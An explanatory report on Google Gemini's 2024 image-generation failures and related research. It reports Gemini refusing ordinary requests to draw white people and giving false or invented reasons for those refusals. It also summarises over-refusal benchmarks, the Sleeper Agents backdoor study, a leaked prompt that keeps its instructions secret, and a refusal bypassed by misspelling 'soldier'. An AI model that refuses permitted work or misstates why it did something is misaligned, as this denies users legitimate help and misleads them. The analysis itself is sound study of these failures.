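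"Fixed" is a simplification. Two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, sat in the US Senate in the 1870s, so a picture of a Black senator from the 1800s could be accurate. A picture of a female senator from that century would be inaccurate, because the first woman served in 1922, as Robertson pointed out. The ideal rule is better stated with probabilities. The simple rule draws its added words from the same distribution, *P(w)*, for every request, while the ideal rule draws them from *P(w | x)*, the distribution that suits the request *x*. *P(w | x)* is broad for a dog walker, but for a senator from the 1800s it falls almost entirely on white men, with a small probability of Black men to account for Revels and Bruce.

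Google didn't publish the weights its rule used, but suppose, as an illustration, that for an open request the rule draws separately for each picture, with a one-in-six chance of showing a white person. About 48% of four-picture sets would then contain no white person, since five sixths to the fourth power is 0.48. A user who posts such a set may therefore have seen a common result of the rule, and people who post screenshots will tend to pick those sets.

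Some of the disputed requests have no obvious right answer. Robertson thought an all-white set made historical sense for German soldiers but much less for "an American woman", where the problem is how to represent a varied population in a handful of pictures. The request for "a pope" is ambiguous because it gives no date, so a user might want a likeness of past popes or might be imagining a future one. Raghavan's phrase about cultural and historical contexts doesn't settle which reading Gemini should follow.

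Ars Technica suggested that Google could simply tell the system not to insert diversity when a prompt involves a historical subject. That instruction would have fixed the pictures of the soldiers, but it might not have fixed the picture of the pope, and it wouldn't have applied to the blonde Scandinavian woman, who isn't a historical subject. Willner similarly argued that a good system has to depict history accurately and also depict a present in which not all chief executives are white men and not all flight attendants are Asian women. Both tasks require knowledge of the particular subject, which one general rule can't supply.

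### How literally did Gemini obey?

The evidence supports only part of the account people often give, which is that Google wrote a rule, forgot the exception, and Gemini followed the rule exactly. The rest of that account may also be true.

We can be most confident about Imagen 2. If the rewriter sent it a prompt for a Black German soldier and it drew one, it followed its prompt. The rewriter's part is less certain, because "the rewriter did what Google told it to" could describe two quite different situations.

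In one, Google wrote instructions to vary the race and gender of people whenever the user hadn't stated them, with no exception for history, and a language model applied them. In that case, the mistake was in the instructions, and anyone who read them carefully could have found it.

In the other, the rewriter learned its habit from examples. Suppose the examples all involved mechanics, teachers and people walking dogs. "Vary everyone whose race isn't stated" and "vary everyone whose race isn't fixed" would give identical rewrites for all of them, so training would not favour the second rule over the first. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the same difficulty with a maze in which every door was red. The rewriter might learn the broader rule and apply it to prompts about 1943, even if everybody who worked on it would have rejected the result.

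If Solana's account is right, the two situations may be mixed together. A preamble of several pages could have included a sentence about historical accuracy, though nobody outside Google knows whether it did. If it did, the third model could still have failed to follow that sentence when writing its examples. Or the examples could have included some correct historical cases, but too few for the small model to learn from. In that second case, Google would have specified the right behaviour in both the preamble and the examples, and the small model would have failed to learn it. The system's behaviour would then have departed from its design specification, and the usual account, that the system did what it was told, would be wrong.

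It isn't clear from Google's statements which of these happened. Raghavan's "failed to account for" suggests that something was missing, but that could have been from a text or from a set of examples. Hassabis's "too bluntly" fits either. Albergotti's judgement that nobody at Google set out to depict the Pope as a woman is about intentions, and is compatible with both a bad sentence and bad training data.

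Gemini's inconsistency is also weak evidence against a fixed rule. The founders in Robertson's pictures were white on the same day that the senators weren't, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a model that follows a written instruction varies from one attempt to the next. Google was probably also changing the system that week, since it had said it was working on the problem "immediately".

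The pictures of medieval kings are a little more informative, because the user had explicitly asked for historical accuracy. A rewriter with a working exception for history should have left that request unchanged, so it is fairly likely that no such exception was operating. Google may never have written one, or it may have been lost in training.

Hassabis's estimate of a few weeks is weak evidence that the problem came from training, because retraining a model takes longer than editing a system prompt. But Raghavan had promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back, and after such a public failure Google would have wanted that even for a one-line change.

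To settle the question, an outsider would need the preamble, a sample of the training pairs and the rewritten prompt for a request such as the 1943 soldier. If the preamble lacked the exception, Google wrote a bad rule. If the preamble included it but the training pairs didn't, Google taught the rule badly. If both included it, the rewriter failed to learn the exception.

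## Gemini's refusals to draw white people

Gemini also refused requests for images of white people while granting the same requests for other groups. Google's failure to make an exception for historical subjects doesn't explain this, because these users specified a race and most of their requests weren't about history.

### The paired requests

Users found the pattern of refusals by changing one word of a prompt at a time. In the best-known test, they asked for a "glamour shot" of a couple and changed only the ethnicity, according to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*. Bangkok Post's *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports the same result for couples. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* collected pairs of prompts about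 families and scientists, and DIGIT reproduced a pair about a king and queen.

| Request | Gemini drew | Gemini refused |
|---|---|---|
| A couple | Chinese, Black, Jewish, South African | White |
| A king and queen | Black | White |
| A family | Black | White |
| A scientist | Black, Hispanic | White, "Caucasian", "European" |
| One person, with only a race given | None reported | White, Black |

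In the tests in the last row, Fox's testers asked several times for a picture of a white person, and Gemini declined each time. It also declined to show a Black person, but offered images that "celebrate the diversity and achievement of Black people" and then produced pictures of Maya Angelou, Barack Obama and others. (Google had tuned the generator not to depict real people, so these were probably existing photographs.) It did the same for Native Americans and Asians. When the testers asked for images celebrating the diversity and achievement of white people, Gemini replied that it was "hesitant".

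Crimmins reported a more even result in the Daily Dot article *Why Google’s new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence of white people*. Gemini refused requests for images of both a white person and a Black person, with the message that it could not create images "based solely on someone's race or ethnicity".

Gemini could draw white people. In Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), a Washington Post reporter describes six requests that didn't mention race, including ones for a teacher, an engineer and a gay couple, and all six returned white people. Gemini seems to have refused when a user typed "white" or something similar.

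Most of this evidence is screenshots that people posted because they were striking, and hardly anyone repeated a request enough times to estimate how often Gemini refused. But the pairs come from many different users and outlets, so the asymmetry was probably real, even if nobody knows its size.

### "Way more cautious than we intended"

Raghavan gave a separate explanation for the refusals. He wrote that the model had "over time" become "way more cautious than we intended" and wrongly treated some "very anodyne prompts" as sensitive. He added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

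The rest of his post supports his account of Google's aim. He thought Gemini should honour a request for a "white veterinarian with a dog", and asking for a white scientist is the same sort of request. The refusals therefore went against what Google said it wanted.

The explanation for the historical pictures also doesn't cover these refusals, because a rule that varies race only when the user hasn't stated one would not apply to a request for "a white couple".

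Some users reported a third behaviour, posting screenshots in which Gemini drew nonwhite people although the prompt had specified a white person, according to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*. That would need a cruder fault than the missing exception, such as a rewriter that added its words without checking whether the user had already named a race. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, suggested to the Washington Post that Google might have been generating more pictures than it displayed and ranking those of darker-skinned people higher. Either mechanism could explain why Gemini's pictures didn't match the prompt, but not why it refused to draw white people.

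### A rule, a learned habit or a filter

Google may simply have given Gemini a written instruction not to generate people by ethnicity. The wording of the refusals fits this. Two outlets quote almost the same sentence, that Gemini is "unable to generate images of people based on specific ethnicities", and the user who wanted a white family got a reply that such content was against Gemini's guidelines.

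But that rule would forbid the Chinese couple too, so Gemini must have applied it very unevenly. One guess is that the rule conflicted with the diversity instruction. A language model instructed to show a range of people might treat "a white couple" as an attempt to get around that instruction and "a Black couple" as compatible with it. Gemini's reply to Fox about white achievements was similar, objecting that the media had historically favoured white people. Nobody has published a rule of this kind from February 2024.

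The caution could also have come from training. Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model can then also refuse harmless requests that resemble them. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by taking harmful requests from a training set and removing only the harm. For example, they changed a request about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents into one about how to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. Before safety training, a version of the Llama 3 model refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on the harmful requests alone, it refused all of the cleaned-up ones. It still refused 71% when the training also included ordinary requests, given four times the weight. When Xue and colleagues reworded the requests to be much less like the originals, the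 rate fell to 45%.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, put the same idea into a formula. If a developer trains a model to refuse a request *x*, the chance that it refuses some other request *x′* changes roughly in proportion to how similar the model treats the two as being:

*ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)*

Here *K* measures how much a training step on *x* also shifts the model's response to *x′*. Asking how to "eliminate jobs at my company" is harmless, but for the model it is similar to asking how to "terminate" people one dislikes. As Lu and colleagues trained models for longer, the models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. When the two larger models refused over 90% of harmful requests, they also refused more than 20% of the harmless requests that looked harmful.

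This is a good match for Raghavan's "over time". A written rule doesn't become more cautious by itself, whereas successive rounds of training could have made Gemini warier without anybody deciding that it should be. (Whether a habit learned this way counts as inner misalignment depends on how strictly one takes the term.)

It is harder to explain why Gemini refused to draw white people in particular. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that mentioning a group can be enough to trigger a refusal, and that the effect differs between groups. One Llama model refused 16% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people and 12% of those about Latinos. Another refused a user who had only written that they were proud to be Jewish. Hate speech often targets these groups, so if Gemini followed the same pattern, it should have been at least as likely to refuse the Jewish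 couple as the white one. The training explanation therefore needs a further assumption, perhaps that Google's refusal examples included many requests about white supremacy while its approved examples included many pictures of other groups.

The remaining possible explanation is a separate filter. A user who generated pictures of German soldiers told the New York Times that Gemini refused at first, then complied when he misspelled "soldier" as "Solidier". A filter that looks for forbidden words can miss a misspelling that a language model would understand. But Ars Technica published a set of pictures made from a correctly spelled request, so the misspelling may not have been why Gemini complied.

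A filter is the weakest explanation for Gemini's refusals to draw white couples. A filter on finished pictures would also have blocked the pictures of the white teacher and the white engineer. A filter on words would have needed "Caucasian" and "European" on its list. Filters also usually block requests without discussion, whereas Gemini sometimes discussed the request with the user. Crimmins describes a user who asked for "happy white people" and was told that Gemini could show them but wanted to "gently push back". Gemini also objected to "an ideal nuclear family", which names no race. This behaviour looks like that of a language model that is generally wary about social groups.

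Tom's Guide got historically accurate pictures of medieval England from Imagen 2 through another Google tool, ImageFX. This is some evidence that the diversity problem came from Gemini's own layer, but the test didn't include a request that Gemini had refused.

An outsider with full access could tell the explanations apart fairly quickly. If a written rule caused the refusals, deleting it should have ended them at the next request. If they persisted with no system prompt, training was the more likely cause, and they should have faded gradually as the wording moved away from the training examples, as they did for Xue and colleagues. A filter would leave a record of a blocked prompt or picture, and a simple word filter would stop working as soon as the user changed the word. Without access, about the best a user could have done was send each request fifty times in several phrasings, until Google's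 pause made that impossible.

A later clue comes from the blog post *Did Gemini 2.5 accidentally leak its prompt to me?*, which in August 2025 published what appeared to be the system prompt of a newer Gemini image chatbot, though its author wasn't sure the text was real. Nguyen, in *Gemini 2.5 Image Preview*, posted a longer version with largely the same wording. The prompt requires the chatbot to pass every image request along, even one that touches on race or stereotypes, and to leave the judgement to a separate safety system. It also bans replies that begin "I cannot fulfill", as Gemini's refusal of the white glamour shot did.

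If the text is genuine, someone at Google was still trying to stop the chatbot from refusing requests it had not been instructed to refuse. A developer can delete a rule that causes refusals, so it needs to forbid them only if they come from somewhere else, most likely training. However, the passage about race appears only in Nguyen's version, and Google has not confirmed either version. The language model itself probably produced the 2024 refusals, and training probably contributed, whether or not a badly worded rule did too.

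### How often current models over-refuse

Over-refusal is common enough that researchers have built benchmarks for it. One of them, OR-Bench, tests text models with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. Al Hasan and Biswas used it in an audit of 21 openly available models and reported that the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts. Across all their tests, a model's tendency to over-refuse had almost no correlation with its tendency to comply with harmful requests (r = −0.03). The model with the 40.70% refusal rate still complied with 12% of the harmful requests.

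Google's models have had the same trouble. The company's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) acknowledges that the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, "over-refused on a wide variety of benign user requests", and describes training the new models to do so less. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash still refused 16 of 100 harmless OR-Bench prompts, though none of 100 neutral ones. A smaller version, Flash-Lite, refused 11 of the OR-Bench prompts, and 34 when the researchers attached a blank image to each. Since a blank image doesn't change what a request means, models can evidently refuse for reasons unrelated to what the user wants.

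*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether image generators refuse harmless prompts, partly in response to the Gemini episode. It has 4,600 prompts in nine sensitive categories, such as one for a Minecraft tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks. Imagen 3, the successor to Gemini's 2024 image model, refused 29% of a sample of the prompts, and 13% of those in the discrimination category. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model had tended to refuse, so these figures don't show how often Imagen 3 refuses in everyday use.

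Their most useful result for the Gemini case is that DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of the prompts when they were sent through OpenAI's API and 51.7% when they were sent through the ChatGPT website. The image model was the same, so the layers around it must account for most of the difference. Unlike Al Hasan and Biswas, they also found that image systems that were better at avoiding harmful pictures tended to refuse more harmless requests.

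Google's more recent Nano Banana 2 still refuses many prompts about race. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) sent several thousand prompts about social groups to recent image generators. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of them, and for 44.0% of those about race, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed on 0.3% overall. Some refusals are understandable, since many of the prompts come from a dataset built to test for stereotypes, but one refused prompt asked for Persian people "described in terms of their social and cultural outlook", with no insult and nothing violent or sexual.

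White people no longer seem to be the group most affected. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini models on requests to alter photographs of people, and reports more refusals when the requests involved Asian and Hispanic identities than when they involved Black or white ones. That makes a deliberate policy against one group a less natural explanation for uneven refusals in general, though it can't rule out such a policy in 2024.

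### The reasons Gemini gave

Gemini's explanations for its refusals were often false. Its responses to users included the claim that it couldn't draw people of a specific ethnicity, but it drew Chinese and Black couples that same week. Its explanation to Fox was that a picture of a white person "reinforces harmful stereotypes", but it gave no such explanation for a picture of a Black family meditating in a living room.

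The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered this more worrying than the pictures. He thought Google had deliberately trained Gemini to respond in ways that users plainly didn't want and to be untruthful about why. He compared it to the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to misbehave on a particular cue. The model was then also deceptive in other ways, such as calling the moon landing a fake when its prompt indicated that this answer would get it deployed. Mowshowitz feared that a model that learns to mislead people about race will learn to mislead them about other things.

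The argument requires that Gemini had some access to the real cause of its refusal and had learned to give a different one, but it may have had no access. A language model writes an explanation, like anything else, by continuing the text so far. If training or a filter caused the refusal, the cause doesn't appear in that text, and the model will supply a reason that usually accompanies refusals of that type, such as "harmful stereotypes."

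One exchange in Crimmins's article supports this reading. Asked for the Founding Fathers, Gemini replied that it couldn't show them all together because "there is no single photo capturing them all". Gemini generates images, so it doesn't need a photo, and the men lived before photography. No company would train a chatbot to give that excuse, since it doesn't protect anyone or hide anything. Gemini seems to have made it up on the spot, and it could have made up the reasons about stereotypes in the same way.

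The case for deception is stronger if there was a written rule. The rule would then have been in Gemini's instructions, so "against my guidelines" would have been roughly true and "unable" would have been false. A developer can also tell a chatbot to keep its instructions secret, as Nguyen's version of the 2025 prompt does at the end. In that case, it is the company that deliberately misleads the user.

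A developer could test whether Gemini's stated reason for a refusal reflects the actual cause by changing the cause and checking whether the reason changes. Google could have removed whatever was blocking images of white couples, then asked Gemini to explain a refusal that had a different cause. If Gemini still gave the same explanation about stereotypes, that would show the explanation had never described the cause. Mowshowitz's worry would still have some force, because training examples that pair refusals with stock moral reasons teach a model to give those reasons whether or not they are true.

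## The same instruction in other image generators

Google blamed its own tuning for Gemini's historical pictures, but within weeks journalists also got American founders of several races from Meta's and Adobe's generators. Each company had its own image model and training pictures, which suggests that the cause was something else they had in common. The most likely cause is the practice of steering a generator towards a range of people whatever the subject. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) then tested that practice by adding a diversity instruction to historical requests and measuring what changed.

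### Meta and Adobe

Meta's generator, Imagine, ran inside Instagram and Facebook messages and used Emu, an image model Meta had trained on public pictures from those two services. On March 1, eight days after Google's pause, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported that Imagine had drawn Black popes and many racially mixed groups of founding fathers. A request for people in American colonial times returned a group of Asian women.

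The prompt "Professional American football players" returned only women in football uniforms, not a range of people. A rule that picked its added words at random separately for each picture would rarely produce that result, but one that picked them once for the whole set would do so about half the time.

Imagine also refused prompts containing certain words, including "Nazi" and "slave". This blocks some of the worst requests but not those without a forbidden word, such as the ones for founders. Meta didn't immediately comment. Ars Technica had already noticed what looked like inserted diversity when it tested Imagine in December 2023, before Gemini could draw people.

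Google's politics can't easily explain why Adobe's image generator, Firefly, made similar mistakes. *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) describes Adobe as a traditionally run company without Google's history of employee activism. Adobe had trained Firefly on stock, openly licensed and public-domain images. When Albergotti tried requests like the ones that had embarrassed Google, Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787.

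He also asked Firefly for a comic book character who was an old white man. It drew one, along with a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. The request stated the race and sex, so the missing exception for history can't explain this result. Firefly seems to have varied race and sex regardless of the request.

An Adobe customer had complained of the same problem with the company's image generator, Firefly, in May 2023, nine months before the outcry over Gemini. The customer wanted an elderly white man for a comic and kept getting "one black, one hispanic, one asian, one white". Picking one of four groups at random for each picture would produce one of each only about 9% of the time, so Firefly may have been designed to include every group. A single complaint is weak evidence of that, but it does show that the problem was public well before Google launched its feature.

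Adobe told Semafor, Albergotti's publication, that the pictures were "inadvertently off base" and that it could fix such problems by retraining or adjusting filters. It also said that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events". That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the comic book character, who was neither photorealistic nor historical.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *Adobe Firefly AI Generates Historically Inaccurate and Racially Misleading Images* (2024) classes the pictures as an "AI Incident" because they spread misleading or offensive content. This classification is based on harm, so it would be the same whatever had caused the pictures.

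Nobody has published the instructions that Meta or Adobe used, if they used any. Adobe's statement mentions "diverse datasets" but not added words. More varied training pictures might explain some of the Vikings, but they wouldn't explain images that contradict the words "white man" in a prompt, so some active steering is more likely.

### The UCLA experiment

Wan and colleagues sent the same historical request to the same image model with and without a diversity instruction, a comparison that users of Gemini, Imagine and Firefly couldn't run.

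The first step was to list historical groups whose make-up was known. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposed events between 1700 and 2024 on six continents, and groups of people who took part in each. A search program fetched Wikipedia passages about each group, and GPT-4o used them to label which races or genders had taken part and which had predominated. After some pruning, 600 groups labelled by race and 156 labelled by gender remained.

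Wan and colleagues call all 756 entries fact-checked, but GPT-4o did most of the checking. Two student volunteers reviewed 130 entries by hand and judged about 93% of the labels correct. The race entries are split evenly between six continents, so they cover much more than white history, and a careless instruction could just as easily add white people to historical scenes that had none.

Each request asked for the faces of representative people from one group at one event. Wan and colleagues added one of two instructions. One was "from diverse racial groups", adapted from wording that Bianchi and colleagues had tried on Stable Diffusion. The other, from Bansal and colleagues (2022), added the condition "if all individuals can be" a member of the group "irrespective of their skin color or races". Neither instruction made an exception for history. For the gender entries, they changed the wording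 to refer to gender.

The requests went to DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. A program called FairFace found the faces in each picture and classified the race of each as white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino.

Two of their measures matter most here. For race, they are:

*Accuracy on groups present = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7*

*Excess diversity = (groups shown − groups that took part) / 7*

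Suppose only white people took part in an event, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture correctly shows one of the seven groups and correctly leaves out four, so its accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. It shows three groups when one took part, so its excess diversity is 2/7, or 29%.

If the picture instead shows only Black people, its accuracy is again 5/7, because it wrongly includes Black people and wrongly omits white people but correctly omits the other five groups. Its excess diversity is zero, because it shows one group and one group took part. Most people would call this picture the less accurate of the two, so neither score reliably measures how wrong a single picture looks. The scores are more useful when averaged over many pictures.

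Wan and colleagues also scored whether each picture had the right predominant group. A fourth measure, an F1 score, accounts for both wrongly added and wrongly omitted groups.

### What the instructions did

These are DALL·E 3's race results. In cells with two figures, the left one is for the wording "from diverse racial groups" and the right one is for the "irrespective" wording.

| Added to the request | Accuracy on groups present | Excess diversity |
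|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| A diversity instruction | 56.6%, 56.4% | 28.4%, 31.0% |
| The instruction and "Think step by step" | 64.8%, 62.9% | 21.1%, 23.5% |
| The instruction and facts recalled by a language model | 66.1%, 60.9% | 22.0%, 26.3% |
| The instruction and facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6%, 69.5% | 15.0%, 14.4% |

DALL·E 3 got about two and a half of seven races wrong per picture without an instruction and about three with one. With an instruction, the number of surplus groups also rose from 1.3 to at least 2, and accuracy on the predominant group fell from 77% to 72%.

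The two wordings had nearly the same effect, which is a little surprising because "from diverse racial groups" plainly requests diversity, while the "irrespective" wording only states a condition that is false for many of these events. DALL·E 3 seems to have varied the people in response to any mention of race and openness.

The instructions made the pictures more diverse in 54.7% of the race cases. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all race cases. Where diversity rose and accuracy didn't fall, some of the added people may have belonged to groups that had taken part.

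Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less than DALL·E 3's, from 63.7% to 60.8% with the "irrespective" wording and to 58.6% with the other, plausibly because DALL·E 3 follows text more closely. If so, a bad instruction will reduce accuracy more in generators that follow their prompts better.

Wan and colleagues summarise the effect as a 181.66% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity. That figure is the average of four relative increases for DALL·E 3, about 50% and 63% for race and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases are so large partly because the starting value was small. There is also probably a copying error in the gender data, because DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion have identical results on all four measures, to two decimal places, with the words "from diverse gender groups". Two different models are very unlikely to have produced those numbers independently. The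 race results don't depend on the suspect data, and their average increase is 57%.

### Supplying the facts

Wan and colleagues proposed a remedy that keeps the diversity instruction and adds historical facts to the prompt. In one version, a language model uses what it learned in training to describe the group's racial make-up, then turns that description into an instruction for the image model. In the other, it bases the description on retrieved Wikipedia passages.

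Retrieved facts worked better. They raised accuracy to 68.6% and 69.5%, above the level without any diversity instruction, and brought excess diversity below its starting point. Recalled facts were less reliable, and with the "irrespective" wording they did worse than telling the model to think step by step.

Wan and colleagues are more dismissive of step-by-step thinking than their race results warrant, since it recovered most of the lost accuracy. It did badly on gender. They explain that even when the reasoning had correctly identified that only men took part in an event, the diversity instruction could lead the model to plan how to change that. Gemini's description of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, with the right number of people but the wrong mix of genders, looks like the same failure.

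The test of retrieved facts also somewhat favored the remedy. The remedy searched Wikipedia with the same kind of queries that Wan and colleagues had used to build their answer key, so it retrieved much of the evidence behind the answers used to grade it. The gain would probably be smaller for a company whose users ask about obscure events or phrase their requests loosely.

### How much weight the scores can bear

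The absolute accuracy figures mean little. White people were in 383 of the 600 groups, and the other six races appear 970 times in total. An image generator that drew only white people for every event would wrongly include them 217 times and omit other races 970 times. With 1,187 errors in 4,200 labels, its accuracy would be about 72%, higher than DALL·E 3's under any condition.

The comparison between conditions is more reliable. The F1 score, which penalises omissions more heavily, showed the same pattern. It fell from 60% without an instruction to 52% with either instruction, then rose to about 63% with retrieved facts.

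DALL·E 3's results are harder to interpret because OpenAI's own diversity instruction may already have been active. If so, the experiment measured only the additional effect of a second instruction. Stable Diffusion is a cleaner test. Wan and colleagues ran it themselves, without a company's prompt rewriter, and its accuracy still fell when they added the instruction.

The face classifier also makes mistakes. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) compared FairFace with another classifier on 5,000 generated pictures, and the two agreed on race 90.8% of the time. Small error rates matter a lot because one mislabelled face can add a whole group to a picture. If FairFace mislabelled 5% of faces, a picture of ten white people would have a 40% chance of appearing to include another group. Such errors probably account for some of the 19% excess diversity at the start, but they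 don't explain the rise well because they affect pictures made with and without the instruction.

Wan and colleagues showed that a short instruction with no exception for history makes other companies' image models less accurate about who was present at historical events. They couldn't test Gemini because Google had paused its generation of pictures of people, and the two instructions they used were not Google's. Their experiment therefore doesn't measure how large the effect was in Gemini.

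### Errors without any instruction

Image models also get history wrong without a diversity instruction. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić generated 30,000 pictures with three openly available models, from prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". They compared the people pictured with GPT-4o's estimates of who would plausibly have been doing each activity. The models generally overrepresented white people relative to these estimates, but overrepresented non-white people in some categories, including farming and religion. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić acknowledge that GPT-4o's estimates are no substitute for historical records, so only the large differences are strong evidence of error.

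The objects were often wrong as well. An automated check flagged anachronisms in 20% of one model's pictures of the 19th century and 25% of its pictures of the 1930s, including a person with a laptop in the 1930s. The check agreed with human judges 75% of the time. The models seem to draw the objects that usually go with an activity without adjusting enough for the date.

This makes some later benchmarks hard to interpret. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MMDT*, scored eight image generators for "overkill fairness", meaning historical inaccuracy in the pursuit of diversity. Zero is ideal, and scores ranged from 0.449 for DALL·E 3 to 0.636 for Amazon's Nova Canvas. Xu and colleagues took the scores to suggest that all the generators sacrifice accuracy for fairness.

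That can't be the whole explanation. Flux, which anyone can download and run without a company's hidden instruction, scored 0.561. It also produced the most lopsided results of the eight in Xu and colleagues' test for social stereotypes. A generator that draws such a narrow range of people is hardly sacrificing accuracy for diversity, so the score must include a lot of ordinary error.

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to seven video generators, which scored between 0.28 and 0.45. As a group, they over-represented white people more than image generators did and made fewer overkill errors, which Potter and colleagues read as a sign of a trade-off. The trade-off is less clear among individual generators. Amazon's Nova Reel and CogVideoX-5B, an open model, over-represented white people by nearly the same modest amount, but Nova Reel scored 0.446 for overkill and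 CogVideoX-5B only 0.300. Amazon's generators came last in both tests. A hidden diversity instruction would explain that, but the scores alone can't establish that there was one.

Deleting the diversity instruction would therefore have replaced the conspicuous errors in Gemini's historical images with ones that fewer people notice, such as white people in places where hardly any lived.

### Blind and informed instructions

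*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that the missing condition matters. The study tested nine image models on 60 short prompts. Twenty, such as "farmer", left race and gender open, while the other 40, such as "pope" or "samurai", implied a particular race or gender.

They scored each model on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the groups shown that belonged in the image, and recall is the share of the groups belonging in the image that were shown. For example, a model that draws only white male chief executives has perfect precision but poor recall, while one that draws popes of both sexes has a precision of one half on gender.

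Nearly all the models, including Google's Imagen 3, had high precision and low recall. The exception was Adobe's Firefly, which had the best recall but noticeably lower precision, meaning it still included people who didn't belong. It also had the best overall score, because Friedrich and colleagues weighted the two kinds of error equally. A company that had just been through a failure like Google's in February 2024 might weight them differently.

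Friedrich and colleagues then tried several ways of making pictures from the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 more diverse. One method pushed each picture towards a randomly chosen gender and race, whatever the prompt. This improved diversity but added people where they didn't belong.

Another version first used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to complete a sentence about what gender and descent the face of, say, a pope would have. The majority answer over several runs determined which traits could vary, and the system then rewrote the prompt to vary only those. This version had the highest precision and recall in the comparison, which included Firefly.

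Both systems used the same image model and had the same aim of producing varied pictures. The system that checked the subject first avoided the errors made by the one that applied its instruction regardless of subject. This is good evidence that the unconditional instruction caused the errors, rather than the aim of variety.

It also bears on Albergotti's view that the problem is a technical shortcoming inherent in the architecture of generative AI and will ease as models understand language better. He may have been right that it would ease, but it did not take long, as Meta released Llama 3 the month after his article appeared.

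The benchmark is small and fairly easy, though. Its prompts are bare labels, whereas a real user is more likely to ask for a couple in Germany in 1820. The researchers also chose the right answers themselves, and they counted "olympic medal winner" as a prompt with a settled race, which is hard to defend.

*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) demonstrates mathematically that factuality and fairness trade off against each other. The conflict arises for any single request where the true distribution is uneven. If everyone in a group was white, a set of pictures can't both match the facts and spread evenly over the races. But a developer doesn't need both for the same request, and the informed rewriter came close to providing whichever one suited the subject.

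### What counts as an accurate picture

All these tests assume that someone can say who belongs in a picture. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), which reports a user study of image tools, calls the "factuality tax" an "overly restrictive framework". Some participants worried that diversity conflicted with the facts, but several cared more about whether it seemed authentic. In one case, an image added to a depiction of the suffragette movement highlighted part of the movement's complicated racial history without hiding the racism.

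This is a fair objection to treating diversity and accuracy as opposites. It applies best to subjects that were more diverse than the usual pictures show. For those subjects, the more diverse picture would also score higher on the UCLA measure, which counts every group that took part. The objection applies much less to the German soldiers.

Newer general benchmarks don't necessarily test for the Gemini error. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) has one checklist item on whether a picture reflects its historical period, with technology, clothing, architecture and lifestyle as examples, and another on whether the picture avoids tying particular genders to particular professions. A picture of a Black soldier in a correct German uniform of 1943 could pass both.

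## Google's repair and later ways of instructing models

Google turned off Gemini's ability to generate images of people on February 22, 2024. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind hoped to restore it within a few weeks, but it returned about six months later, with a new image model and only for paying customers.

### The relaunch

In late August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced Imagen 3 for all users of the chatbot. Only paying subscribers would be able to generate pictures of people, at first in English and as an "early access version". Google still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, and very gory, violent or sexual scenes. In October, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024), free users could make pictures with Imagen 3 but needed a subscription, at $19.99 a month, to include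 people. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reports that Google later lifted that restriction.

Google didn't explain what it had fixed. Dave Citron, the Gemini product director named by NBC Los Angeles as the announcement's author, mentioned "technical improvements to the product", better evaluation sets, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and "clear product principles". The last three involve deciding what the system should do and checking whether it does it. They fit Sergey Brin's complaint that Google hadn't tested the feature thoroughly, and they suggest that Google hadn't properly decided what it wanted before the first launch.

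The long delay doesn't show whether the fault was in training or in a system prompt, because Google replaced the whole image model at the same time.

### What Google measured in Imagen 3

The technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) is more informative about where the fault lay, because it compares the new image model with Imagen 2, which generated the February pictures. Google gave both models generic requests for images of people and used automatic classifiers to sort the results by apparent gender, age and skin tone. It measured skin tone on the Monk scale, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

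| Generic requests for people | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine-looking people | 67.3% | 62.5% |
| Skin tones 1–3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Skin tones 7–10 | 8.9% | 18.3% |
| Prompts that gave only one gender | 50.0% | 15.5% |
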